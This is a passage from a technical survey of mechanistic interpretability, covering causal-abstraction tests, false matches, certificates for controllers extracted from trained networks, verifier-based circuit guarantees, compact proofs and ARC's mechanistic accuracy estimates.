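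Their last network learned seven tasks and had 99,712 connections in its shared part. For each task, they measured how often removing a circuit changed the answer and how often the circuit alone preserved it, then combined the two rates. (The printed formulas reverse both conditions.) Circuits with under 1% of the connections overlapped when their tasks were related, as with three tasks that use edge lengths. But the network solved some tasks badly, with only 36% test accuracy on depth-first search. The researchers also did not turn these larger circuits into readable algorithms, so the circuits narrow down where each computation happens without showing what is computed.

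### Translations that do the work themselves

The most general objection is that the translation between network and rewrite can do the algorithm's work itself. Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that almost any network matches any algorithm, relying on the fact that the network's states usually preserve all the information in the input. A sufficiently complex translation can identify the input from the state and compute the value the algorithm would have. When translating back, it can produce a state that makes the network give the predicted answer.

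Their proof assumes that the network solves the task, that no two inputs lead to the same state, and that every layer has a state leading to each possible answer. It also requires the network to have enough layers and neurons for the algorithm's steps. The researchers then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on completing sentences like the one about Mary, John and the necklace. The two smallest models never learned the task, so the proof doesn't cover them, but a complex translation could still match them to an algorithm for it.

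The usual response is to restrict the translation, most often to linear maps, so that it can't do arbitrary computation. The results then look more sensible. In a Pythia model that began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, a complex translation gave almost perfect scores throughout training, while the linear score rose roughly in line with the model's ability. But a linear test will miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, as some small recurrent networks do. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found such a variable in a pretrained large language model. Neuroscientists similarly disagree about whether linear maps from brain activity to models are too strict or too permissive.

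Repeating the whole search on an untrained copy of the network is an easy way to detect a translation that is too powerful. If the untrained copy scores as well as the trained one, the score is not evidence of anything the network learned. The complex translations clearly fail this test, with perfect scores on untrained language models and over 80% on a small untrained network that compares pairs of vectors.

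Held-out interventions check whether a translation has memorised its examples. When Sutter and colleagues fitted the translation on one set of names and tested it on another, the accuracy was low. In their other experiments, the translations worked on new test data. The held-out inputs should therefore differ in kind from those used for fitting, for instance by containing new names.

### A false match that passes these checks

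None of these replies reliably rules out parasite features, which are false matches like the one between a subject's gender and the verb. In 2026, Sutter and colleagues proved that a linear translation can create a parasite feature whenever one direction in the state separates the inputs clearly enough and another changes the output, even if the network never connects the two. A similar result holds for pure rotations, under stricter conditions.

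One example is a plausible account of how the language model Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers. In 27 + 64 = 91, the last digits produce a carry, and in 18 + 11 = 29 they do not. If the model stores the carry as a variable, copying it from the second sum into the first should change 91 to 81. No rotation alone made this work reliably, but a mapping that also stretched two of the dimensions did, including on new test sums.

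The researchers then examined the plane formed by those two dimensions. Moving along one diagonal separates sums with a carry from those without, while moving along the perpendicular diagonal changes the answer by ten. In ordinary runs, every sum lies in a middle region where the answer stays the same, so the model does not normally use the second diagonal to carry. Removing the plane lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at about 99.1%. This is strong evidence that the plane is unnecessary for addition, but not conclusive, because other parts of the model might have compensated.

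An untrained copy would probably not expose this false match, because the direction that changes the answer exists only after training. Testing an absurd algorithm on the trained network is a better control. For example, the same method could use the carry to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which makes no sense for addition. If the absurd algorithm scores as well as the proposed one, the score gives little reason to believe either. Removing the supposed variable is also a useful test, because a network that depends on it should perform worse without it.

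### Many explanations for the same network

Several different algorithms may get a perfect score, even with a simple translation. Suppose the network from the beginning of this section adds a, b and c in one step. If we change the direction in its input that represents a + b and leave c alone, the output will always match that of an algorithm that adds a and b first. If we instead change the direction for b + c and leave a alone, the output will always match that of an algorithm that adds b and c first. Both rewrites pass on every pair of inputs, although the network does neither addition first.

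Méloux and colleagues counted how often this happens in networks small enough to search exhaustively. In their exclusive-or network, they found 85 circuits that reproduce its answers perfectly. These circuits averaged about 536 consistent interpretations each, more than 45,000 in total. When they started from two candidate algorithms instead, they found 159 perfect matches in different places.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one algorithm match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Sun and Toneva also note that even a single algorithm and network can be aligned in several ways.

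These counts are high partly because the task is simple. Exclusive-or has only four inputs, apart from noise, which leaves few ways to distinguish two intermediate quantities in a test. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, with no clear further drop beyond four functions. But a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone, so a harder task can still leave many valid explanations.

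Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation did not single out one candidate, and they question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different algorithm. Checking intermediate states helps catch errors such as the 1/x rewrite, but the 45,000 interpretations already satisfy a consistency requirement much like component equivalence. Méloux and colleagues also suggest requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network, including the parts it leaves out. This would eliminate some candidates, but nobody has shown that only one would remain.

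They also consider accepting several explanations, as physicists do with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of mechanics. This is reasonable for predicting or controlling the network if the explanations agree on the cases of interest, but less satisfactory for learning which algorithm the network runs. That requires inputs or interventions on which the explanations differ, such as the measurements that separated the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm. Nobody has yet run such a test on the rival explanations of NeuroSAT.

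### Removing a component

Many of these tests remove part of a network, and the result depends on what replaces it. A neuron whose activity is always 5 carries no information about the input, but setting it to 0 may still ruin the network's answers. Setting it to its average, which is also 5, changes nothing. But averages can also be misleading. A neuron that is always either −1 or 1 may average 0, a value the rest of the network never normally receives from it.

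In Casper's challenge, the solvers first set the detectors for the negative image to zero. Almost every image moved to class 1, because the resting level of those neurons was below zero. The solvers then used each neuron's lowest observed value instead. For images resembling the negative, removing its detectors this way reduced agreement with the original answers to 50%, while removing the hint's detectors had hardly any effect. For images resembling the hint, the pattern was reversed. Setting the neurons to zero would have hidden these separate roles.

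Copying activity from real inputs, as causal scrubbing does, avoids giving individual neurons impossible values, but it can still create combinations of values that no real input produces. Researchers should therefore choose the replacement activity before the test and report whether other reasonable choices give the same result.

Duplicate components can also hide faults in the rewrite. If two components do the same job, replacing either one with a faulty step from the rewrite may leave the answer unchanged, because the other still works. Replacing both at once would reveal the fault. Palumbo and colleagues sketch an axiom that covers every combination of replaced components, but they cannot check it efficiently, since a network with 34 components has about 17 billion combinations.

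## Proving that the rewrite and the network agree on every input

All the tests described so far use a sample of inputs, so a network and its rewrite may still disagree on an input nobody tried. A certificate is a proof that two procedures agree on every input in a stated domain, which can include inputs of any length.

### Pairing the states of two procedures

The usual method is to find a simulation relation, a list of which states of one procedure correspond to which states of the other. The proof then has two parts:

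1. The starting states are paired.
2. Whenever two paired states receive the same input, both procedures give the same output and move to states that are also paired.

By induction, the procedures agree after any number of steps. This is step agreement established by proof, except that a relation may pair one state with several others.

Take the two-state machine for running parity from the MIPS example, and call its states even and odd. A small recurrent network can do the same with a single number h, which starts at 0:

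h ← relu(h + x) − 2·relu(h + x − 1)

It answers "odd" if h is above 0.5. We pair even with h = 0 and odd with h = 1. The starting states are paired, and only four cases remain:

| Paired states | Input x | Machine's next state | Network's next h |
|---|---|---|---|
| even, 0 | 0 | even | 0 |
| even, 0 | 1 | odd | 1 |
| odd, 1 | 0 | odd | 1 |
| odd, 1 | 1 | even | 2 − 2 = 0 |

These four checks cover every possible list of bits.

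Training would rarely produce a weight of exactly 2, so suppose it produced 2.02. The state then drifts slightly, but we can pair even with any h from −0.02 to 0.02, and odd with any h from 0.97 to 1. If h is in the odd range and the next bit is 1, h becomes 1 − 1.02h, which lies between −0.02 and 0.011. The other three cases also stay within the ranges, so this network is right on every list.

If the weight is 1.98, no such ranges exist. Each 1 changes h to 1 − 0.98h, and the values for even and odd slowly approach 0.505 from opposite sides. The network is right on every list with fewer than 228 ones, but it wrongly classifies a list with exactly 228 ones as odd. The two weights are equally far from 2, and tests on lists of 200 bits could not distinguish the networks.

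### A controller that works on a grid

In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) produced certificates for programs extracted from trained networks. Each network is a controller that works on an unlimited grid of symbols. At every step it reads the symbol in one cell, writes a symbol there, and moves to another cell or stops. The controller's state has a fixed size, but the grid provides as much memory as the task needs.

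Their main design is the differentiable finite-state transducer (DFST). Its state h is a list of numbers, and it has three tables of weights for each symbol x:

new state = A[x]·h

scores for what to write = B[x]·h

scores for where to move = C[x]·h

The controller performs the write and the move with the highest scores. An ordinary finite-state machine is the special case where h contains a single 1 that marks the current state. In a variant called the Softmax DFST, every column of every table holds probabilities that add up to 1, so an entry of A[x] can be read as the chance of going from one state to another.

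For each task, Papazov and colleagues wrote an expert program by hand and recorded what it read, what it wrote and how it changed its position. They trained the controllers to imitate these recordings without showing them the expert's internal states. For binary addition, a controller trained on 25 recordings of sums with at most three digits per number made every move correctly on 5,000-digit numbers. These included a sum of two numbers consisting only of 1s, which takes about 50 million steps. In one comparison, the controllers from all nine training runs passed tests on random 5,000-digit numbers, but only five also passed tests on numbers that repeat a single digit. Price and colleagues had found a similar weakness in the Neural GPU.

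Another controller learned to run Turing machines written on the grid. Turing machines are tables of rules for reading and writing symbols on a tape, and they can express any computation. The controller trained on 75 recordings of five machines, with inputs of at most five symbols. It then ran those five machines and five new ones correctly on inputs of 500 symbols.

### From the controller to an explicit machine

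Papazov and colleagues extracted finite-state machines in two ways. One resembles MIPS in that it clusters the network's states:

1. Run the controller on sample inputs and record its states.
2. Link any two states within a distance ε of each other, and treat each linked group as one state of the machine.
3. If the same group and symbol lead to several groups, merge those groups.
4. If states in one group call for different actions on the same symbol, halve ε and start again.

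The other method sharpens the probabilities in Softmax DFSTs. Training continues for 5,000 more updates with a penalty of 1 − (sum of the squared probabilities) on each column. A column split evenly between two entries has a penalty of 0.5, while a column with entries of 0.99 and 0.01 has a penalty of about 0.02. The penalty's weight rises steadily, which pushes every column towards a single 1. The researchers then keep only the largest entry in each column.

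They obtained eight machines and proved that each one writes and moves exactly as the expert does on every valid input:

| Task | Expert's states | Clustering: states (checks) | Sharpening: states (checks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 11 | 22 (50) | 17 (52) |
| Binary multiplication | 32 | 61 (130) | 52 (201) |
| Decimal addition | 19 | 52 (266) | none |
| Decimal multiplication | 108 | 182 (1,509) | none |
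| Running any Turing machine | 15 | 44 (160) | 28 (162) |

The decimal tasks have no machines from sharpening because the Softmax DFSTs failed to learn even small training sets for them.

### How a certificate works

The expert for binary addition takes the digits of the second number one at a time, from the right, and adds each to the first number in place. For 101 + 11 (5 + 3), the first number changes from 101 to 110 and then to 1000. After k digits, the first number equals its original value plus the value of those k digits. This is true at the start and each addition keeps it true, so the final result is the correct sum.

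The proof compares the expert with an extracted machine by dividing a run into 27 phases, such as propagating a carry or returning to a marker. Each phase pairs the expert's state with one or more of the machine's states. For the 22-state machine, 50 checks then confirm that paired states write the same symbol, make the same move and lead to paired states.

The proof also has to show that the phases cover every possible addition, because the extracted machine has no rule for situations that never arose in the sample. For example, after picking up a digit of the second number, the expert always reads two blank cells on its way back to the first number. The proof derives this from the distance between the digit and its destination, so it holds for numbers of any length.

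GPT-6 Astra, a language model, wrote all eight proofs, and Papazov and colleagues verified the arguments. A program checks the individual transitions, and the induction is an ordinary written proof. Anyone who wants to understand the 22-state machine can read the 11-state expert instead, because the two behave identically on the grid at every step.

Stating the domain precisely also exposed a difference between the two versions of the universal controller. Both correctly run every binary Turing machine on every nonempty binary input. When the input is empty, the version from sharpening can take a step, but the version from clustering cannot, because it has no rule for a blank as the first symbol.

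### Why long tests cannot replace the proof

Papazov and colleagues also built false controllers that match the experts on all inputs of the length used in training. The one for addition counts the digits of the first number and stops when it reaches a fourth. It has 14 states, only three more than the expert. It makes the same moves as the expert on all 196 pairs of binary numbers with at most three digits each, counting leading zeros. On 1111 + 1, it stops at the fourth digit and leaves the sum unfinished, while the expert writes 10000. A 38-state false controller for multiplication similarly stops at the sixth digit of the first number.

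Training usually avoided these mistakes. In each of the two binary tasks, six Softmax DFST runs used networks large enough to represent the false controller, and five of the six passed the longest tests. This suggests that training tends to produce rules that work at any length, but it does not guarantee that a particular network has learned one.

Longer tests would expose both false controllers, so we would like to know what length is always sufficient. For machines that only read their input, we can determine whether two machines agree on every input by checking every pair of states they can reach together. For controllers with a grid, Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can compute a sufficient test length for every pair of controllers from their descriptions.

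The proof starts with any program P and builds two controllers from it. On an input of n symbols, both simulate n steps of P with identical writes and moves. If P has halted by then, they finish with different actions; otherwise they finish with the same action. The two controllers therefore agree on every input exactly when P never halts. If we could compute a sufficient test length, we could run both controllers on all inputs up to that length and learn whether P ever halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program.

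The result rules out a universal recipe, but a proof can still succeed for a particular pair of controllers, as the eight certificates do.

### The unproved link to the network

The certificates cover only the extracted machines and the experts, not the trained network. A network is also a finite-state machine, because a computer stores each of its numbers with limited precision. But the 11 numbers in the binary adder's state can take about 10¹⁰⁶ combinations of values, far too many to pair one by one. Papazov and colleagues instead prove that the network matches the extracted machine under an additional assumption.

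For clustering, the assumption is **graph stability**: adding any further valid runs to the sample would leave the extracted machine unchanged, apart from the names of its states. Every new run would then follow the existing machine, so the conclusion follows almost immediately, and nearly all the difficulty lies in the assumption. To support it, the researchers added the recorded runs one at a time and noted when the machine stopped changing:

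| Task | Last change at about run | Runs in total |
|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 4 | 100 |
| Running any Turing machine | 23 | 100 |
| Binary multiplication | 42 | 100 |
| Decimal addition | 143 | 250 |
| Decimal multiplication | 1,870 | 2,000 |

The evidence is good for binary addition and weak for decimal multiplication, where the machine was still changing late in the sample. The runs also used short numbers, at most ten digits for addition and five for multiplication. The parity network with a weight of 1.98 would look stable on inputs that short.

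For sharpening, the assumption is **bounded leakage**. The extracted machine's state corresponds to a list with a single 1, and leakage is the total difference between that list and the network's actual state. The assumption is that, on every valid input and at every step,

largest leakage + 2 · (largest rounding error in a score) < margin

where the margin is the smallest gap between the score of the correct action and that of its closest rival. Leakage and rounding then cannot change which action wins.

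After sharpening, the largest entry in every column of the arithmetic controllers was within about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ of 1, so very little leaks in a single step. Over 50 million steps, however, leaks of this size could add up to more than any possible margin, unless later steps correct them as they do in the parity network with a weight of 2.02. The measured probabilities are not enough to determine whether this correction happens.

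The long additions that the networks completed before extraction are direct evidence that the networks follow the experts, but only on the tested inputs. The researchers also checked most of the extracted machines on inputs of length 100, but compared them with the experts, not the networks.

All eight certificates also require an expert program to compare the network with. Papazov and colleagues wrote theirs before training began. A similar proof for NeuroSAT would first require someone to write a complete program with definite rules, because Textbook NeuroSAT leaves too many steps unspecified.

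### A transformer built to follow DPLL

Agreement with the network is easier to prove if people choose the weights by hand. In *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) constructed a transformer that solves SAT by DPLL, the backtracking method from which CDCL developed. Like CDCL, DPLL guesses and deduces, but after a contradiction it undoes a guess without learning a new clause. The transformer writes each move as text, which becomes part of its input for the next move.

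The construction represents clauses and assignments as lists of 0s and 1s, with one position per literal. For three variables, the order is x₁, x₂, x₃, ¬x₁, ¬x₂, ¬x₃. The clause (¬x₁ ∨ x₂) becomes

(0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0)

If x₁ is true and the other variables have no value yet, every literal except ¬x₁ could still be true:

(1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1)

Multiplying the lists position by position and adding the results gives 1, so x₂ is the only literal in the clause that could still be true, and it must therefore be true. A result of 0 for any clause would mean a contradiction. An attention head can do this calculation for all clauses at once.

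Attention only approximates these exact counts, so Pan and colleagues also prove that large enough weights keep the error small. Their theorem is that for any limits on the number of variables and clauses, some transformer with seven layers and five attention heads correctly decides every formula within those limits whose clauses have at most three literals. They prove it by showing that the transformer simulates DPLL. For p variables, it writes at most p·2^(p+1) symbols, or about 42 million for 20 variables. In their tests on formulas of that size, it never wrote more than 500.

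The transformer was built for formulas with up to 20 variables and 88 clauses, and it classified all 102,000 test formulas correctly. Raising these limits requires a new network, because the width and weights depend on them.

The theorem does not apply to trained networks, even those trained on written-out runs of this procedure. Pan and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on such runs, and the transformers got over 99% of the answers right on formulas with as many variables as in training. But only 86% to 99% of the transformers' written runs, depending on the data, followed DPLL at every step. Accuracy also fell sharply on formulas with more variables.

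### What automated verifiers can guarantee

Verifiers can prove narrower claims about networks that nobody designed by hand. Hadad and colleagues used one called α,β-CROWN for the image-classifier circuits mentioned earlier. They set the components outside the circuit to zero and required that

|circuit's score for the correct class − full network's score for it| ≤ δ

for every image within a small distance of a chosen one, meaning that no pixel differs by more than ε. To check this, they joined the network and a copy of the circuit to the same input and had the verifier bound the difference between their outputs. Verifiers of this kind calculate ranges for the values inside a network, much as we did for the parity network with a weight of 2.02.

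Each certificate covers the regions around three images. In the table below, a filter is a small pattern detector that the network applies across the whole image.

| Task | Parts of the network | Average certified circuit | ε | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 15.8 | 0.01 | 2.0 |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 19.2 | 0.015 | 2.0 |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 29.6 | 0.001 | 5.0 |
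| Steering an aircraft on the ground | 8 filters | 6.8 | 0.005 | 0.92 |

The last network predicts a single number, so its tolerance applies to that number. In the other three, a difference of 2 or 5 in a score could change the chosen class. A separate test on handwritten digits therefore required the correct class to keep the highest score. The circuits certified in that test averaged 12 neurons.

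The guarantee requires larger circuits as the regions grow. When Hadad and colleagues enlarged the regions for handwritten digits by raising ε from 0.01 to 0.05, the average circuit grew from 15.8 to 28.8 of the network's 31 neurons. A circuit that large is nearly the whole network, so it explains very little.

They also certified circuits against changes in the replaced components. They let these components take any values that inputs from a given region could produce, instead of setting them to zero. Circuits selected using zeros or average values as replacements passed this check in only 33% to 63% of cases. A certified circuit passes by construction, which partly addresses the concern that the result of removing a component depends on what replaces it.

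Even for small networks, verification can take too long. With a limit of 45 seconds per query, 1% to 5% of cases in the main tests of changed inputs remained undecided. Current verifiers cannot handle the largest models. Compact proofs give a weaker guarantee, a lower bound on accuracy.

In principle, researchers could use a readable rewrite in place of the circuit. They would compile the rewrite into a network, as Pan and colleagues did with DPLL, and join it to the original network. The verifier would then compare the original network with the rewrite directly, but neither team has tried this.

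## Scoring an explanation by the guarantees and estimates it gives

Exact certificates require a network to follow its rewrite on every input, and most trained networks are too irregular for that. We can still judge an explanation by how much it lets us conclude about the network without running every input. For example, someone who knows how a network finds the largest number in a list should need less calculation to prove that the network is usually right. If the explanation is wrong or leaves out something important, the proof will be long or the guarantee will be weak.

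### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this idea on small transformers that return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They trained 151 networks, each with one attention head and about 8,300 weights, from different random starting points. The average accuracy was 99.92%. There are only about 16.8 million possible lists, so they could run every one and compare each guarantee with the true accuracy.

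The networks attend mostly to large numbers. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention a number receives by about 3.4, so in the list 3, 8, 5, 6, the 8 gets about 90% of the attention, the 6 about 8% and the 5 about 2%. The networks then copy what they attend to, which gives 8 the highest score. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only if all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of lists.

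Each proof combines a computation with a written argument. The computation takes a network's weights and returns a number, and the argument shows that this number never exceeds the network's accuracy, whatever the weights are. The argument is short, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the amount of arithmetic in the computation. They worked out the explanation on one network, wrote 102 computations, and ran them on all 151 networks. They also checked the approach on 604 networks trained on lists of other lengths.

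Running the network on all 16.8 million lists is a proof, but it uses no explanation. A much shorter proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. In the list 3, 8, 5, 6, the largest number is 8, the network gives its answer at the position of the last number, 6, and the 3 and 5 are distractors. If the network is right on every list with only one kind of distractor, such as 3, 8, 3, 6 and 5, 8, 5, 6, it is also right on the mixture. The proof therefore only has to check each combination of largest number, last number and distractor, assuming the worst order for each.

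Some proofs are even shorter because they don't check combinations of three numbers. For each pair of largest and last number, they group all the distractors well below the largest and assume the most harmful one. This works only because small numbers receive little attention, whatever the last number is.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
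| Run every list | 141 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Check pairs of numbers | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Check pairs, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |
| Check pairs, with simplified attention scores | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |

(Gross and colleagues round the operations and unexplained numbers to powers of two.)

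The network is guaranteed to agree with the program "return the largest number" on at least 95.3% of all lists. Proving this takes about four million times less arithmetic than running the network on every list. The proofs that check pairs take even less arithmetic but give much weaker guarantees. Simplifying the attention scores saved no arithmetic in a network this small.

The two proofs in the middle of the table take the same amount of computation but combine worst cases differently. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts that both depend on a number y. If y is 0, the first part is 0 and the second is between 9 and 11. If y is 1, the first part is 10 and the second is between −1 and 1. The total is never below 9. Taking the worst case of each part separately gives 0 − 1 = −1, which combines the first part at y = 0 with the second part at y = 1. The better method moves the second part's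 average (10 or 0) into the first part, which is then 10 for both values of y. The second part then varies only by ±1, so the bound is 9. This change alone raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%.

The last column counts the numbers needed to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure are right. Shorter proofs tend to leave fewer of these unexplained numbers, and Gross and colleagues conclude that shorter proofs require more understanding. Part of this correlation is built in, since a proof with more unexplained numbers usually has more to check.

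Comparing networks under the same proof gives better evidence. The simplified attention scores depend only on the size of the number receiving attention. This simplification is more accurate in some of the 151 networks than in others, and the guarantees tend to be higher where it is more accurate. For one type of proof, differences in its accuracy account for about 41% of the variation in the guarantees. The guarantee can therefore be used to measure how faithful the explanation is.

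Worst-case proofs also avoid the choice between zeros, averages and other replacements for the parts of a network that an explanation ignores, because Gross and colleagues assume the values that do the most damage. If the explanation is wrong, the guarantee is weaker but still holds.

### Comparing explanations of group operations

*Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) used compact proofs to judge competing explanations of neural networks. The networks learned group operations, which are rules for combining two things, such as modular addition. In the main example, the network receives two of the 120 rearrangements of five items and must output the rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both in turn.

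Other researchers had already published explanations of such networks, but Wu and colleagues could not get a useful accuracy guarantee from those alone. After they found further structure in the weights, their fuller explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, in about a third of the time needed to run a network on every pair. This suggests that the earlier explanations left out something the networks' accuracy depends on, though it doesn't make them false. The new explanation is also incomplete, or at least hard to turn into a proof, for the other 55% of networks.

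### Small errors that add up

An explanation can be nearly right about every part of a network and still give no useful guarantee for the whole. In the networks that find the largest number, the table of attention scores is the product of several smaller tables of weights. One simple pattern in that table is about 620 times as strong as the next, so replacing the table with that pattern loses little. To save the computation of multiplying the smaller tables, Gross and colleagues also tried simplifying each one first and assuming that the errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the accuracy guarantee was worthless.

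A rough calculation shows why. If we add 32 errors of size 1 with unrelated signs, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 5.7. In the worst case, it is 32. If the error grows by these factors at each of three successive steps, it typically reaches about 181, and in the worst case 32,768.

The method of bounding an error can matter as much as the error itself. One group of proofs simplifies the direct connection from the last number to the answer, which has little effect in these networks. The average guarantee was 63.3% with a careful bound on the resulting error and about 0.0003% with a cruder one.

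Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate in practice. They also found no way to verify the copying step with little compute, and their proofs gave no new kind of insight into the networks. They suggest replacing strict guarantees with estimates that assume typical errors.

### Estimates that compete with sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which also funded the work on compact proofs, uses such estimates as its test of whether someone understands a network. An explanation of the network should yield a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy, meaning one deduced from the network's structure rather than from its answers on examples. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) explains this test and introduces a collection of small recurrent networks and transformers, with 8 to 1,408 weights, for people to try it on.

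A mechanistic estimate can be very poor. For a network that chooses between ten answers, one could guess an accuracy of 10% without looking at the weights. ARC therefore compares estimates with random sampling, which anyone can do without understanding the network. If the true accuracy is a, running the network on n random inputs gives an estimate with

mean squared error = a·(1 − a)/n

If a network's accuracy is 95.3%, an estimate from 10,000 random inputs is typically off by about 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate that uses the same amount of computation must be at least as close on average to compete with sampling. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic procedure can always match sampling with equal computation, given suitable advice about the network.

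One close estimate could be luck, so the method has to work on many networks. One way to get them without much compute is to add enough random noise to one network's weights to change its accuracy substantially, and repeat.

### A network with ten weights

The networks ARC has studied most are those that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest one described in ARC's *AlgZoo* handles lists of two numbers, so it has to find the position of the smaller number. It has two neurons and ten weights, and it gets about one list in 13,000 wrong.

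A version with weights chosen by hand never makes a mistake. After reading the numbers x and y, its neurons hold

p = relu(y − x)  and  q = relu(x − y)

The score for the first position is p − q, and the score for the second is q − p. On the list 3, 8, p is 5 and q is 0, so the scores are 5 and −5, and the network correctly picks the first position.

The trained network has less tidy weights. After rescaling its neurons, which doesn't change its answers, we get for positive x

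p = relu(y − αx)  and  q = relu(γx − y)

where α is at most 1 and γ at least 1. The network picks the first position if u·p is greater than v·q, for positive weights u and v. There are three cases:

- If y is less than αx, only q is positive. The network picks y, which is correct.
- If y is greater than γx, only p is positive. The network picks x, which is also correct.
- If y lies between these values, both can be positive. The network picks x if y is greater than r·x, where r = (uα + vγ)/(u + v).

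The third case would also be correct every time if r were exactly 1. In the trained network, r differs from 1 by about one part in 2,048. Negative values of x give three similar cases, with another r equally close to 1. The network is therefore wrong only if the ratio of y to x lies between 1 and the corresponding r.

To turn this into an error rate, we can plot each list as a point with coordinates x and y. The mistakes fill two thin wedges, one for positive and one for negative x, each with an angle of about half of 1/2,048 radians. ARC draws both numbers independently from a normal distribution, so every direction from the centre is equally likely. The error rate is the wedges' share of the full circle:

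(1/2,048) / 2π ≈ 1/12,900

This agrees with the measured rate and takes only a few operations. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to estimate the rate as closely, because even 13,000 runs would contain only about one mistake.

ARC also has a stricter test, called surprise accounting, which measures how much an explanation leaves to coincidence. A check that would succeed half the time by chance adds one bit of surprise. For this network, ARC counts 14 bits for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparisons in the easy cases, and 22 for both values of r being so close to 1, a total of about 40. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no larger than the amount of selection, also in bits, that training applied to the weights. It finds it plausible that training applied 40 bits of selection to this network, since training probably had to make both values of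 r almost exactly 1, but it does not calculate the actual amount.

### From 32 weights to 432

Going through every case becomes impractical as lists grow, because the number of cases can increase exponentially. For a network with 32 weights that handles lists of three, ARC used approximate symmetries to treat many cases together. The resulting estimate roughly matched sampling, and ARC believes it more or less fully understands this network. It has not managed this for the next network it studied closely, which has 16 neurons and 432 weights and handles lists of ten.

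| Weights | Numbers in list | Accuracy | ARC's view of its understanding | Accuracy of a handmade network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Full | 100% |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less full | 99.99% |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Incomplete | 99% |

Part of the largest network in the table is easy to read. For each new number x, two of its neurons, A and B, approximately follow

A ← relu(A + B)

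B ← relu(x − A − B)

where both updates use the old values. On 3, 8, 5, 6, A goes through 0, 3, 8, 8 and B through 3, 5, 0, 0. Their sum is 3, 8, 8, 8, the same sequence as the running maximum in the simple scan. A holds the maximum before the latest number, and B holds the amount by which the latest number raised it.

Three more neurons build on these two. Two of the three each approximate the result of leaving one recent number out of the list so far, taking the maximum of the rest, and subtracting the latest number. Leaving out a number is useful because it lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number in the list.

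ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maximums. It is 99% accurate, but it has 22 neurons, while the trained network has 16. Given their accuracies, the two networks must disagree on at least 3.7% of lists. The handmade network is therefore a different solution to the problem, not a faithful rewrite of the trained one. Most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC could not match them to neurons in the handmade version. It also did not account for the errors in its approximate formulas, which grow as the neurons become more complex.

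Commenters on ARC's *AlgZoo* got further. One described four of the neurons with a formula based on the largest number so far, the second largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. The formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the neurons' activity, though only about 95% on some groups of inputs. Another found that the network's state moves along a spiral, with the angle indicating the position to report. Someone replied asking that commenter to derive the observed correlations from the weights and turn the argument into an estimate of accuracy.

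In January 2026, ARC wrote that matching sampling on this network would be "a major research breakthrough". The network's 432 weights are harder to explain than those of Swaroop's far larger addition networks, which follow a simple pattern, so the difficulty depends on more than size. Most of the 432 weights have no known pattern, and ARC wants the explanation to account for the network's mistakes as well as its successes.

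An explanation could also pass ARC's test and still be wrong about which inputs the network fails on. A successful procedure might not be readable. ARC calls its approach ambitious and mechanistic, but says it may not be interpretability.

### Readable neurons in large networks

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a widely read essay from October 2026, Goodfire researcher Cammarata takes a much more hopeful view of large networks, arguing that most individual neurons are understandable. Many researchers had believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons when they run short of space, so they used tools such as sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts. Cammarata thinks they misread the evidence and can study the neurons directly.

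The essay's preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B treats a neuron's positive and negative activity separately and calls each a pole. About 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on how one treats weak activity and what counts as one job. Uses that seem unrelated often have a common origin. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

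Other researchers were sceptical, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems any easier. Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall outlook. Cammarata acknowledged that some readers had taken the claims too far.

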